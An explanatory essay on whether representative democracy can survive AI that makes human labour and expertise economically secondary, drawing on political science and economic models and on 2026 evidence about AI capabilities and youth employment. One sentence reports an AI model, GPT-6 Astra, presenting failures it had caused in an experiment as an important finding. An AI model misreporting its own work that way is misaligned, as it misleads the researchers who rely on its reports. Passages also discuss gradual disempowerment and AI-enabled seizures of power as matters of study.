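# Whether representative democracy can survive AI that makes human expertise and labour economically secondary

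## What does the question mean?

Representative democracy is a form of government in which all adults may vote in free, competitive elections that decide who governs, and the losers give up office. It took hold in countries whose factories, armies and public offices depended on the labour of the people who gained the vote. Artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do work that once required human thought, might end that dependence. Economists and political scientists have begun to ask how that would affect democracy.

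The question concerns a country where elections take place on schedule and officials count the votes honestly. One party wins and the other goes into opposition. But if four in five citizens stopped working tomorrow, the country would produce nearly as much as before, because AI systems and robots do most of the work. The army could still fight, and the ministries could still issue permits and pay pensions. Today, as Restrepo (2025) observes in *We Won't be Missed*, the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working. No country has yet reached the point where it could do without most of its workers, and how close any has come is an empirical question. What it would mean for democracy to survive in such a country is partly a matter of definition, and people who disagree about whether it can survive often have different definitions in mind.

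### Two accounts of democracy

The political scientist Adam Przeworski gives the most minimal definition, that "democracy is a system in which parties lose elections". Good Authority, a political science site for general readers, ranks this line among the discipline's most important ideas. Losing matters because a ruling party that wins every election gives no evidence that it would leave office if it lost. *Who Decides What Is Democratic?* (Przeworski 2024) includes the freedom to remove a government in the definition, but not equality, justice or good policy. Przeworski asks whether a French immigration law he finds repulsive is undemocratic. By his criterion it is not, because a freely elected parliament passed it.

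Przeworski grants that real competition requires civil and political rights, neutral election officials and a predictable legal order as well as voting, so even this minimal conception is "not so minimal". Democracy in this sense is also not common. In the lecture slides *Democracy*, Przeworski (2024) counts 555 elections since the Second World War that changed who held power, and 320 coups that did the same.

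Another political scientist, Robert Dahl, gave the fuller account in *What Political Institutions Does Large-Scale Democracy Require?* (Dahl, 2015). He argues that the citizens of a country are too many and too scattered to meet and make laws together, so the only workable solution he sees is for them to elect their top officials and be able to dismiss them at a later election. This requires six institutions. Elected officials control policy. Elections are free, fair and frequent. People may criticise the government without fear of severe punishment. They can get information from sources that no government or single political group controls. They may form parties and other independent associations. Nearly every adult who lives permanently in the country holds all these rights. The last institution came late, and women in Belgium, France and Switzerland could not vote in national elections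 until after the Second World War.

Dahl (1971), in *Democratization and Public Opposition*, points out that the Soviet Union had universal suffrage but almost no legal opposition, while Britain at the end of the eighteenth century had lively opposition but a tiny electorate. Neither was a democracy in the modern sense, which requires both widespread voting and political competition.

For most purposes the two accounts cover the same countries, because much of what Przeworski treats as a precondition of free elections is on Dahl's list. They differ on whether responsiveness to citizens is part of what democracy means. In the 1971 book Dahl reserves the word "democracy" for an ideal, a system almost completely responsive to all its citizens as political equals, and he doubts that any large country has reached it. Przeworski would count responsiveness as something people hope to get from democracy.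 So a country could fall far on Dahl's scale and still pass Przeworski's test.

### What "survive" can mean

The survival of representative democracy could mean at least three things. One is that elections still decide who governs. This is the easiest to check, since an observer can see whether incumbents ever lose and whether they leave office when they do.

Another is that governments still respond to ordinary voters. This comes in degrees, and it can drain away while every election remains honest.

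The last is that citizens can still take power back from a government that has stopped obeying the rules. Przeworski's 2024 essay describes how they lose this ability through democratic backsliding, the gradual dismantling of elections, rights and legal limits by people who won office lawfully. The opposition becomes unable to win, or unable to take office when it does win. Courts and other institutions can no longer restrain the executive, and the police put down protests by force. At that point voting is not enough, and citizens need judges whom officials obey, soldiers who refuse orders, or a damaging strike.

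In his 1999 essay *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, Przeworski imagines a country that chooses its government by tossing a coin. On heads the incumbents stay, and on tails they leave. Power changes hands peacefully, but nothing incumbents do affects their chance of staying, so they have no electoral reason to please anybody.

Przeworski uses a simple game-theory model to explain why anyone would obey a coin toss. The winner takes a share *x* of whatever there is to divide, more than half but less than all, and the loser gets 1 − *x*. Each side then compares *D*, the value of carrying on, with *R*, the value of fighting for power instead. *D* is the side's share this term plus what it can expect from future tosses. The arrangement holds as long as *D* is greater than *R* for both sides. Losers wait because they may win later, and winners agree to toss again because the losers could hurt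 them if they refused.

Suppose the imaginary country of AI systems and robots now has two honest parties in place of the coin. Both rely on the same few AI companies for revenue and for running the ministries, and both do what those companies want on every matter the companies care about. Elections decide which party governs, but on those matters voters have no more influence than if they had tossed the coin. Then one winner postpones the next election indefinitely. People strike, but output barely changes. They fill the squares, but the machines guarding the ministries keep following their orders. The losing side can expect to gain almost nothing by fighting, and the winner knew this beforehand. Until the postponement, an election observer would have had nothing to report, although citizens had already lost both their influence on policy and the means to regain it.

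That is an illustration, not a forecast, but a remark in Przeworski's 1999 essay bears on it. He thinks voting is better than tossing a coin because a count of votes, which he calls "paper stones" after Friedrich Engels, also shows roughly how many people would fight on each side. He adds that the count stops predicting who would win a fight once war becomes professional and technical. Votes would still show what people value and what would enrage them, but a ruler could no longer infer from them that the larger side is the stronger one.

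### When work becomes economically secondary

Human work is economically secondary when output would fall only slightly if most people stopped working. By this definition, human work could be secondary even while most people still have jobs.

If a country has a yearly income of 100, of which 60 is paid for work and 40 goes to the owners of machines, buildings and land, its labour share is 60 percent. In this economy, workers and machines each produce less without the other. Under a standard textbook formula (the Cobb–Douglas function, with labour raised to the power 0.6 and capital to the power 0.4), output falls from 100 to about 38 if four in five workers stay at home.

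Years later AI systems have multiplied, yearly income is 1,500, and wages come to 75. Workers as a group earn a quarter more than they did, but the labour share is 5 percent. Suppose also that AI systems can do anything the workers do. Total output is then the sum of what humans and machines produce separately, so if four in five workers stay at home, the country loses 60 out of 1,500, or 4 percent.

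The step from multiplying to adding is the centre of Restrepo's paper. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with computers, at some finite cost in computing. In the simplest version of his model, long-run output is

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the country's stock of computing resources, *H* is the computing it would take to replace everything its workers do, and *A* converts computing into output. With *A* set at 1, the example has *Q* = 1,425 and *H* = 75. The labour share is *H* / (*Q* + *H*). Since *Q* keeps growing and *H* does not, the share heads towards zero.

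Wages need not collapse when human work becomes economically secondary. A worker's wage is set by the value of the computing that would otherwise be needed to do the job. Restrepo proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI, provided that markets are competitive and that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. The proof no longer holds if people and machines also compete for a third resource, such as land or energy. He also argues that people might keep whole occupations that computers could do, such as hospitality and live performance, because the computing has better uses elsewhere. A country could therefore have full employment and decent pay even though its people's work was economically secondary.

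In the United States the labour share is at a record low, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). That is more than ten times the figure at the end of the example. The fall also began long before current AI: the political scientist Carles Boix cites estimates that the share of US national income going to labour was about 64 percent for decades after the war and about 58 percent from the mid-1980s on, as Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, reports. (The two series cover different parts of the economy, so one should not join them into a single line.)

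The labour share is also an imperfect guide to who is needed. The people who keep an electricity grid running receive a tiny share of national income, but the country would lose power without them. The concessions a group can win by stopping work depend on the damage its absence does, which its pay may greatly understate. A falling labour share is therefore a reason to check whether workers' leverage has declined, but it doesn't prove that it has.

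Boix's chapter also names two possible outcomes. Under quasi-automation, AI replaces all but the most highly skilled workers. Under full automation, AI and robots do every productive task, and all income goes to the owners of capital. He expects the following gains and losses.

| | Quasi-automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of capital | Gain | Strong gain |
| Highly educated workers | Gain | Loss |
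| All other workers | Loss | Loss |
| Average income in advanced economies | Higher | Higher |
| Income gaps | Wide | Extremely wide if capital is expensive |

In 2021 Boix thought quasi-automation was more likely than full automation. The economy Restrepo describes comes close to full automation, but people in it still work for pay while their share of income shrinks towards zero. The row on highly educated workers may matter most for politics. Under quasi-automation a minority of specialists could still bring the country to a halt, though everyone else's work would be secondary, whereas under full automation nobody who lives by working would have that power. Neither term specifies how many people own the capital. Boix allows that AI might make machines so cheap that almost anyone could set up an automated workshop, in which case "the owners of capital" would be a large part of the population.

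### What citizens supply

Bargaining power is the ability to make others take one's interests into account because one can withhold something they need. Citizens supply rulers with five such things.

Citizens supply votes, and in a working democracy they can remove a government by voting for somebody else. They supply work, and a strike cuts off goods, transport and profits until employers and ministers would rather settle than wait. They pay taxes, and when enough people refuse or evade them, the government has to borrow, cut its spending or negotiate. They serve as soldiers and police, and conscripts who desert or police who will not fire on a crowd leave a ruler unable to defeat an enemy or put down a revolt. They also supply knowledge. When engineers, doctors, tax inspectors and district officials resign or keep what they know to themselves, nobody can carry out the government's orders.

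*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of explanations for the rise of democracy, includes all of these except the vote itself, though it treats knowledge as the skill of an educated workforce. In practice they overlap. Much tax falls on wages, so a country whose workers earn little will also collect little tax from them.

Withholding any of the five puts pressure on a ruler only when people act together and the ruler has no substitute. Rulers have long looked for substitutes, such as mercenaries for conscripts, loans for taxes and strike-breakers for strikers. AI could replace people's work, their knowledge and much of their armed service, and rulers could draw revenue from its owners' profits instead of from workers' taxes.

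The vote is the exception because a citizen holds it by law, whether or not anyone needs that citizen's labour, and no machine can cast it unless the law changes. In the dependence argument, though, the vote remains effective only while the powerful need the other four.

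## Why might democracy depend on citizens being needed?

According to the dependence argument, governments and the owners of wealth accept elections that may go against them because they cannot run a country without the people who vote. If AI let them run it without those people, they would lose this reason to accept the results.

### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the argument combines claims about how economies work, about the past and about the future.

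1. *Economic.* Governments and owners of capital depend on ordinary people's work, taxes, armed service and knowledge, and would lose a great deal if people withheld them.
2. *Historical.* This dependence is a large part of why rulers and the rich accepted universal suffrage, and of why they have gone on accepting it.
3. *Predictive.* AI and robots will become able to replace most of what ordinary people supply, and governments and firms will use them to do so.
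4. *Economic.* Once that has happened, citizens who withhold what they supply will do little damage, so they will have lost most of their bargaining power.
5. *Predictive.* Law, habit, moral conviction and the vote itself will not be enough to make the powerful answer to citizens, unless people deliberately strengthen them or build something new.

*Conclusion.* Representative democracy will weaken, and may end, unless people act to prevent it.

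In Przeworski's model, both sides keep to the rules because doing so is worth more to them than fighting. If premise 4 is right, automation leaves the powerful with less to lose by starting a fight and citizens with less to gain from one.

Premise 2 contains two claims, one about why democracy arose and one about why it persists, and the first could be true without the second. The fear of strikes might explain why a parliament extended the vote without explaining why nobody took it back when the strikes ended. Von Knebel therefore treats the two as separate questions. Wars end and workers' bargaining power rises and falls, so something must explain why democracies outlast these changes. If that explanation doesn't depend on citizens being useful, democracy could survive even if automation removed its original cause.

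Premise 5 is the easiest to overlook, and much of the disagreement is about it. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) give three reasons why states came to care more about their people over the past few centuries. These are the moral and political ideas of the Enlightenment, wealth and technology that made it possible to help the poor without going bankrupt, and self-interest, since a free and educated population made a state stronger. They expect AI to increase wealth, affect ideas in complicated ways and remove the self-interest. Their pessimism therefore depends on self-interest having been the main reason. In support, they cite the historian Ian Morris, who argues that farming societies became hierarchical and industrial societies freer as technology changed what a successful society required. Even if Morris is right, his pattern covers thousands of years, and a democracy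 could outlive its economic basis by several generations without contradicting that pattern.

The five premises do not assume that AI systems will disobey. Many researchers worry about misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. But Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that people could lose their influence over society even if every AI system follows its instructions.

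A country can come to need its citizens less even when its leaders mean well. A well-meaning finance minister might have to choose between paying for technical colleges and paying for a power station for data centres. If the economy depended on people's work, the graduates' taxes would repay the cost of the colleges. But in an economy that depends on AI, the power station brings in more money, which will pay for hospitals, so she chooses the power station. Later ministers make the same choice for the same reason, and after twenty years the country needs its citizens' skills even less than before.

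### Why governments invest in people

Drago and Laine extend the minister's choice to states and companies in general, which they argue look after ordinary people for two reasons. People repay the investment through taxes or profits, and they can affect who stays in power by voting or credibly threatening revolt. Schools, roads and reliable courts raise citizens' earnings, and so tax revenue. They also give citizens the money, education and legal protection to make further demands. Companies treat staff they cannot easily replace in a similar way, which is why Silicon Valley firms have done their programmers' laundry.

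Drago and Laine use the term "intelligence curse" for what happens when revenue comes from AI instead of people's work. The name comes from the "resource curse", in which governments that live on oil or minerals gain little by educating anyone. They think AI could weaken the incentive to educate people further than oil does, because oil eventually runs out and still takes some people to extract and manage.

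Drago and Laine use this argument to answer the common reply that some jobs are safe because customers will always want a human. Most parents would probably prefer a human teacher, but the state would no longer gain anything from the pupils' future earnings by paying for one, and the parents may have little income to pay for one themselves. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of the average government's revenue across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If that share rose towards the share that oil provides in petrostates, they would conclude that the curse was taking hold.

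Pensioners are a difficulty for this account. Rich democracies spend heavily on retired people, who will never repay the money in work, and one obvious reason is that retired people vote. The second of Drago and Laine's two reasons seems to apply here without the first. But this isn't a clean test, because pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and the country still depends on those workers. No country has yet had an entire electorate whose work it didn't need.

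### The middle class that machines created

Myerson (2026), a Nobel laureate in economics, raises a similar worry without assuming that machines will do everything. *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* starts from the covid-19 pandemic, which divided workers into two groups. The workers he calls networkers could work from home, because they receive text, data and images through the internet, apply what they know, and send out new text, data or images that guide other people in a large organisation. Those he calls caretakers had to go out, because they look after things or people in a particular place. Networkers hold many of the well-paid jobs that involve deciding what an organisation will do.

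Myerson then compares AI with the inventions of the nineteenth century. Motors replaced human muscle, which many caretakers had supplied. Electricity carried information over long distances, which made human brains more useful because somebody had to read the messages and decide how to respond. Large companies and government departments could now manage affairs across the world, and they needed many more educated people to do it. During the twentieth century, a far larger fraction of humanity came to work in such organisations. Myerson thinks the growth of this highly literate middle class may have contributed to the spread of democracy.

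AI instead affects networkers, whose whole job is to respond to digital information. With enough examples, developers can train a system to do this as human experts do, so AI could in principle replace anyone who can work remotely. Employers would pay a smaller premium for human intelligence, and people would have less reason to spend years on education. Firms would also have a reason to invest in machines even where training people worked equally well, because newly skilled employees can ask for higher wages. As administration became cheaper, organisations would grow larger with fewer people directing them, and much of the middle class would move back towards local, physical work.

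In the future Myerson describes, most people may still do work that the country needs. If nurses and electricians went on strike, the effects would be immediate, so citizens would keep some of the bargaining power that Drago and Laine expect them to lose. But they would no longer hold the positions in ministries and companies that let them object to decisions, delay them or resign.

This is hard to reconcile with Boix's expectation that highly educated workers will gain from quasi-automation. Many of Myerson's networkers are highly educated, and he thinks their jobs are the ones at risk. The last people who can bring a country to a halt will be a minority of specialists if Boix is right, but may be the people who repair the power lines if Myerson is right. Myerson's historical claim is also tentative. Literacy, office work and democracy all grew in the twentieth century, but so did incomes,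 cities and trade unions, and he offers no evidence that separates their effects.

### Competition between democracies and dictatorships

Governments also need citizens in order to keep up with other governments, and von Knebel's version of the argument centres on this need. He argues that democracies spread partly because they outperformed dictatorships, and that they could do so only by sharing power with the population at large. He cites an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues that income per person rises by about 20 percent after a country becomes democratic. Democracies have also won an unusually large share of their wars, perhaps because leaders who fear losing an election choose their wars more carefully. And they have been better than centrally planned states at noticing and correcting mistakes.

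Von Knebel lists five ways in which automation could end this advantage:

- **Rulers would need fewer people.** Mass armies and an educated workforce both gave rulers a reason to extend the vote, and automation could make both less important.
- **Dictators could process more information.** Soviet planners could not handle the information they needed to run an economy. AI might let their successors do so.
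- **The least scrupulous would gain most.** A government that cares little about safety or privacy can deploy AI sooner and more widely.
- **Dictators would be more secure.** AI could give them a military advantage that makes coups less likely and autocracy cheaper to maintain.
- **Inequality would grow.** The rich have more to fear from voters when the gap between rich and poor is wide, because voters are then likely to demand more redistribution.

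Von Knebel considers better decision-making the democratic advantage most likely to disappear. Losing it need not put democracies at a disadvantage. If AI does the planning and inventing in every country, democracies may do only as well as dictatorships, and a country that is already democratic would have no competitive reason to change. Some of the advantages may never have existed. Von Knebel reports one study of 132 countries that found autocracies less inventive, and others that found no connection between democracy and innovation. Democracy would become a disadvantage only if careless or repressive use of AI made countries more competitive, which is much harder to establish.

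"Life can only get so bad when you're needed," David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Robert Wiblin in an interview. He suggests that once citizens cannot contribute economically, activism is their only remaining source of influence, and he imagines millions of unemployed people campaigning full-time for a larger share of what AI produces. A government that respected their rights might then fall behind one that restricted them. This assumes that paying them, or the protests themselves, would seriously slow a country down.

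The previous section's example, in which AI raises national income to 1,500 and wages total 75, gives some reason to doubt it. The owners of the computing could double every worker's income by giving up about 5 percent of their own. Inequality on that scale might lead voters to demand far more than 5 percent, as von Knebel's last point implies, but it also makes a generous settlement cheap. The owners might still not offer one to people they did not need.

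Von Knebel doubts that rulers' fear of being overthrown was the main force behind democracy, because countries whose citizens own many guns are not noticeably more democratic. He puts more weight on the need for soldiers and skilled workers. But gun ownership is a poor measure of the danger a population poses, since strikers and crowds can threaten a government without guns.

He also observes that for most of the five thousand years in which states have existed, hardly any large state let its population choose its rulers. Whether this makes the past two centuries a temporary departure from the norm depends heavily on which countries one counts, because democracies are rare among all the states that have ever existed but common among rich industrial ones. The historical record can't settle which group an automated country would resemble. To answer that, one has to know why industrial countries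 became democratic, which is the subject of premise 2.

### Why the checks might fail together

If companies stop needing workers, voters can still tell the state to tax the companies. If the state becomes unresponsive, journalists and campaigners can turn public opinion against it. So people who lose influence in one part of society might regain it through another.

Kulveit and colleagues think this is less reassuring than it sounds. Their version of the argument is the broadest, because it covers human influence over the economy, culture and the state together, and allows that power might pass to AI systems rather than to a small group of people. They distinguish explicit influence, such as voting or choosing what to buy, from the implicit influence people have because economies, cultures and states cannot operate without them. A police force, for example, has to recruit from the population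 it polices. They write that such implicit influence is easy to miss because "we have never seen its absence."

They give three reasons why the economy, culture and the state might not rescue one another. The first is that the connections between them can do harm as easily as good. For decades, the tobacco industry used its profits to influence government policy and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies could likewise use their growing wealth to win rules that let them replace more workers and become even wealthier.

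Solving the economic problem can also weaken citizens politically. Suppose a citizen who pays 8,000 a year in tax loses her job and receives a state income of 20,000. She may still live well. But she and others like her can no longer hurt the government by refusing to pay tax, and the government can now hurt her by stopping her income. Citizens have become more dependent on the state's goodwill just when it needs them less.

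Culture raises the same difficulty. In the past, ideas could spread only through people, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and converse could keep such a belief in circulation even after it had ruined those communities. Voters might reasonably ask the government to regulate these systems, but a government that decides what AI may tell people also has some control over what they hear about the government itself.

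Finally, all parts of society have reasons to adopt AI at the same time. Firms adopt it to keep up with competitors, states to keep up with rivals, and individuals because it is patient and always available. As a result, humans might not keep control of any part of society for long enough to regain control of the others.

These arguments explain how a process could work, but they do not establish how fast or how strong it would be. In the tobacco case, governments did eventually tax cigarettes heavily and ban much of the advertising, and smoking fell in many countries. The connections that had helped the industry then worked against it. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that this happened while governments still depended on their citizens, which is the condition they expect AI to remove.

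They also describe a milder outcome, which they call relative disempowerment, that would be hard to recognise. People grow richer, crime falls and public services improve, while human decisions matter less and less. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI systems to advise them, draft the laws and carry them out. Citizens would lose power without the hardship that usually provokes them to defend it.

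### Slow erosion and deliberate seizure

This slow erosion doesn't require a plot, but the same conditions would also help somebody who wanted to seize power. Large projects have always needed the cooperation of many people, some of whom may refuse. In *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 article for 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon employs about 1.5 million. She argues that a handful of people with a large enough AI workforce could carry out projects on that scale without persuading anyone else that the work was acceptable.

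Hadshar describes three dynamics. In the first, a power grab, somebody uses AI to take control of a government or another institution. In the second, economic forces cause most people to lose their leverage while a few become rich enough to influence institutions or bypass them. In the third, which she calls epistemic interference, people become less able to understand what is happening and to act together. Fast technological change could cause this by itself, or the powerful could cause it deliberately.

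She worries most about the three together. People who depend on payments from the state have little to bargain with. If they also get their news and advice from AI systems that a few companies control, they may not notice how much power those companies have gained. Somebody who then tries to take over an institution will meet less resistance, and can use the institution to gain more wealth and control over information, which makes the next takeover easier.

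One objection is that almost everyone, including most people who are powerful today, would lose from such an outcome and so should unite against it. Hadshar agrees that this is in their interest, but argues that they may not recognise it in time to act. She also allows that AI tools could make uniting easier by helping ordinary people organise faster than ever before.

In an interview, Zershaaneh Qureshi suggested to Hadshar that citizens would never give back a vote they had fought so hard to win. Hadshar agreed that countries like the United States would probably keep the vote. But she imagines parties using biased AI systems from large technology companies to select their candidates, who then compete to offer the most generous handouts. In her scenario, voters are content because they are getting richer, while a small group decides foreign policy and what the country invests in. This scenario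 closely resembles the imaginary country with two honest parties in the previous section.

In the same interview, Hadshar explains why she thinks labour is so hard to replace as a source of power. A government can imprison workers, but it can't take their ability to work and use it without their cooperation. It could cancel a payment or seize a shareholding, so citizens who received these instead of wages would hold something less secure, even if it was worth more.

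Hadshar said, with some hesitation, that she feared deliberate actors more than structural drift, because powerful people already behave strategically and she expects them to continue. Kulveit and colleagues put more emphasis on drift. The two dangers call for different defences. Testing AI systems for hidden loyalty to a company's chief executive might stop a coup, but it would not detect drift, such as a finance minister repeatedly choosing to fund power stations over colleges.

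## How close is AI to making human labour and expertise secondary?

A premise of the dependence argument is that AI will be able to replace most of what ordinary people supply. Economists usually reply with the theory of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo developed two centuries ago to explain trade between countries. According to the theory, two parties gain by dividing work even if one is better at everything, because the better one has limited time.

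### Why there is always work, and what it pays

Suppose a law firm has contracts to check and clients' calls to answer. In an hour, an employee can check 1 contract or answer 4 calls, while an AI system on one rented server can check 20 contracts or answer 20 calls. Each call the server answers means one fewer contract checked, while each call the employee answers means only a quarter of a contract fewer. So as long as server time is scarce, the firm should have the employee answer calls and the server check contracts, even though the server is faster at both.

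The same reasoning puts a ceiling on her pay. Her 4 calls save a fifth of an hour of server time, so if a server rents for $50 an hour, her work is worth at most $10 an hour. If better software makes the server ten times as productive at both tasks, her comparative advantage doesn't change, and the firm should still put her on the phone. But her 4 calls now save only a fiftieth of an hour, which is worth $1. That $1 would buy as many answered calls as $10 did before, but rent and food may not have become cheaper. Horses presumably still had a comparative advantage at something after the tractor arrived, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed.

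Comparative advantage also does not reserve the most important work for people. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. His examples of bottlenecks include producing energy, feeding people, moving goods and policing. If people alone did one of these tasks, it would hold back growth as computing became more plentiful, so it would become worthwhile to use some of that computing for the task. People might still do bottleneck work alongside machines, but the only work done by people alone would be supplementary, such as design or crafts. A strike in those occupations would be unpleasant for customers, but the economy could keep growing.

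### A race between automation and investment

Restrepo describes where such an economy ends up, while Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, examine what happens to wages on the way. They divide human work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines take over the tasks that need the least computing first, then the more demanding ones. If there is no upper limit to the complexity of human tasks, some always remain for people and wages can rise forever. If the brain's finite capacity sets a limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse.

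In their model the tasks complement one another, so doing more of one makes up poorly for doing less of another. With the values they use in their simulations, output is

*Y* = 0.5 / (Φ²/*K* + (1 − Φ)²/*L*)

where Φ is the fraction of tasks that machines can do, *K* is capital and *L* is labour. (This holds while capital per worker exceeds Φ/(1 − Φ).) They start with Φ at 0.608, *K* at 4.6 and *L* at 1. Workers then receive about 66 percent of income, and the wage is 1.40. It is this high because capital is plentiful and the tasks that only people can do are holding production back.

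If machines learn more tasks and the amount of capital stays the same, workers crowd into the remaining tasks. When machines can do 82 percent of tasks, labour is no longer scarce and the wage has fallen to 0.50, about a third of its starting level, even though machines still cannot do the other 18 percent.

Korinek and Suh's formula can be used to estimate the effect of a strike, although they do not discuss strikes themselves. If four in five workers stay at home, output falls by 72 percent at the start of their scenario and by 42 percent just after wages collapse. The loss shrinks to 14 percent by the time machines can do about 96 percent of tasks, and after that it shrinks further only as capital grows. There could therefore be a period when workers are badly paid but can still greatly reduce output by striking.

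Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios for how automation affects wages. Automation can lower wages, but investment adds capital, which pushes them back up. If the tasks people can do are unlimited, wages depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. With the parameter values used in the model, wages grow fastest when machines take over 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Above 18 percent a year, wages collapse and never recover, even though people never run out of tasks.

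| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of remaining tasks a year, never complete | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Complete in 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Complete in 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large fraction quickly, the rest slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

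Even in the first scenario, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25 if a resource nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals, accounts for a tenth of income. But Korinek and Suh find that wages would keep growing, even when machines could do everything, if society chose to reserve enough jobs for humans, such as those of judges and priests.

Restrepo's proof that total wages never fall below their level before AGI is compatible with these collapses, because it compares the future with an economy that has no computing at all. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers with no capital would earn 0.50, the same as the wage after the collapse. Today's workers earn more than that because they have machines to work with, and Restrepo's proof does not rule out losing the extra pay.

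### Expertise can lose value while jobs remain

These models mostly treat all labour as the same. The economist David Autor pays more attention to expertise, which earns high pay only if it is necessary and scarce. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), he compares air traffic controllers with school crossing guards. Both prevent collisions, but controllers earn roughly four times as much because their job takes years to learn, while almost anyone can work as a crossing guard.

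Automation can move pay and employment in opposite directions. In *Expertise* (2025), David Autor and Neil Thompson studied four decades of changes in the tasks that make up American occupations. Where automation removed the easy tasks, wages rose and employment fell, because the remaining work required more skill and fewer people could do it. Where it removed the expert tasks, wages fell and employment rose. Satellite navigation is an example of the second case, since taxi drivers no longer have to know the city.

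Autor hopes that AI will let more people do expert work, for example by helping nurses take on some of what doctors do now. That would be good for patients and many nurses, but it would also make each expert easier to replace. A ministry has to listen to specialists who took ten years to train, but it has much less reason to if it can train a replacement in a month. So people could lose the bargaining power that comes from their knowledge even if everybody has a job.

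### What AI could do by late 2026

AI has already outdone human experts at some of the hardest intellectual work. In November 2026 it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. That month Anthropic and OpenAI also released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation that dated from the late 1970s, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discusses in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

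The same generation of models could not do ordinary office work to a professional standard. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the criteria they would apply to an employee. In October, the two best models met 65 percent of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that the best of the newer models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 82 percent, but that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

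Part of the explanation is that a computer can check a proof, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts and tell it which ones succeeded. Nobody can check in the same way whether a research plan is sensible. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that needed judgement. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

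A model that scores 82 percent can't necessarily replace four-fifths of an employee, because somebody still has to find and fix its mistakes, and models probably meet the easiest criteria first. But the economic effect may also be sudden. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because an earlier Claude model could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. People can keep doing a task while scores rise from 50 to 95 percent, then be replaced at it within weeks.

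Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the newest model "almost" AGI, defining AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. He points out that this definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most jobs, where using a computer is one task among many.

### How much firms use it

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). More than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms do. Individual use is broader but often infrequent. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53 percent of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16 percent said they used it daily.

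Companies' profits have changed less than their use of AI. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. That figure counts large and tiny effects alike, so it is a poor measure of the total effect. But it did not change while the models improved a great deal, which suggests that model quality is not the only thing holding companies back.

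### Fewer openings for young workers

If AI were making workers dispensable, the effect would probably appear first in jobs made up largely of tasks that AI can do. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for this effect in the records of ADP, an American payroll company. They followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026, including only firms that were in the data for the whole period. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up.

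Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, it rose by about 4 percent. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the more exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

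Firms had hired fewer of these young people rather than dismissing them in unusual numbers. Their employment fell mostly in occupations where people use AI to do a task outright, and was flat or rising where people use it mainly as an aid. That pattern is the best evidence that AI is involved, because higher interest rates or the end of a pandemic hiring boom would not obviously produce it.

The evidence is weaker than the headline figure suggests. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from about 18 percentage points to about 9. Something other than AI may be hurting graduates, or AI may be hurting them because it replaces what they learned at university. The exposed and unexposed groups had also diverged at times before ChatGPT existed.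 Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

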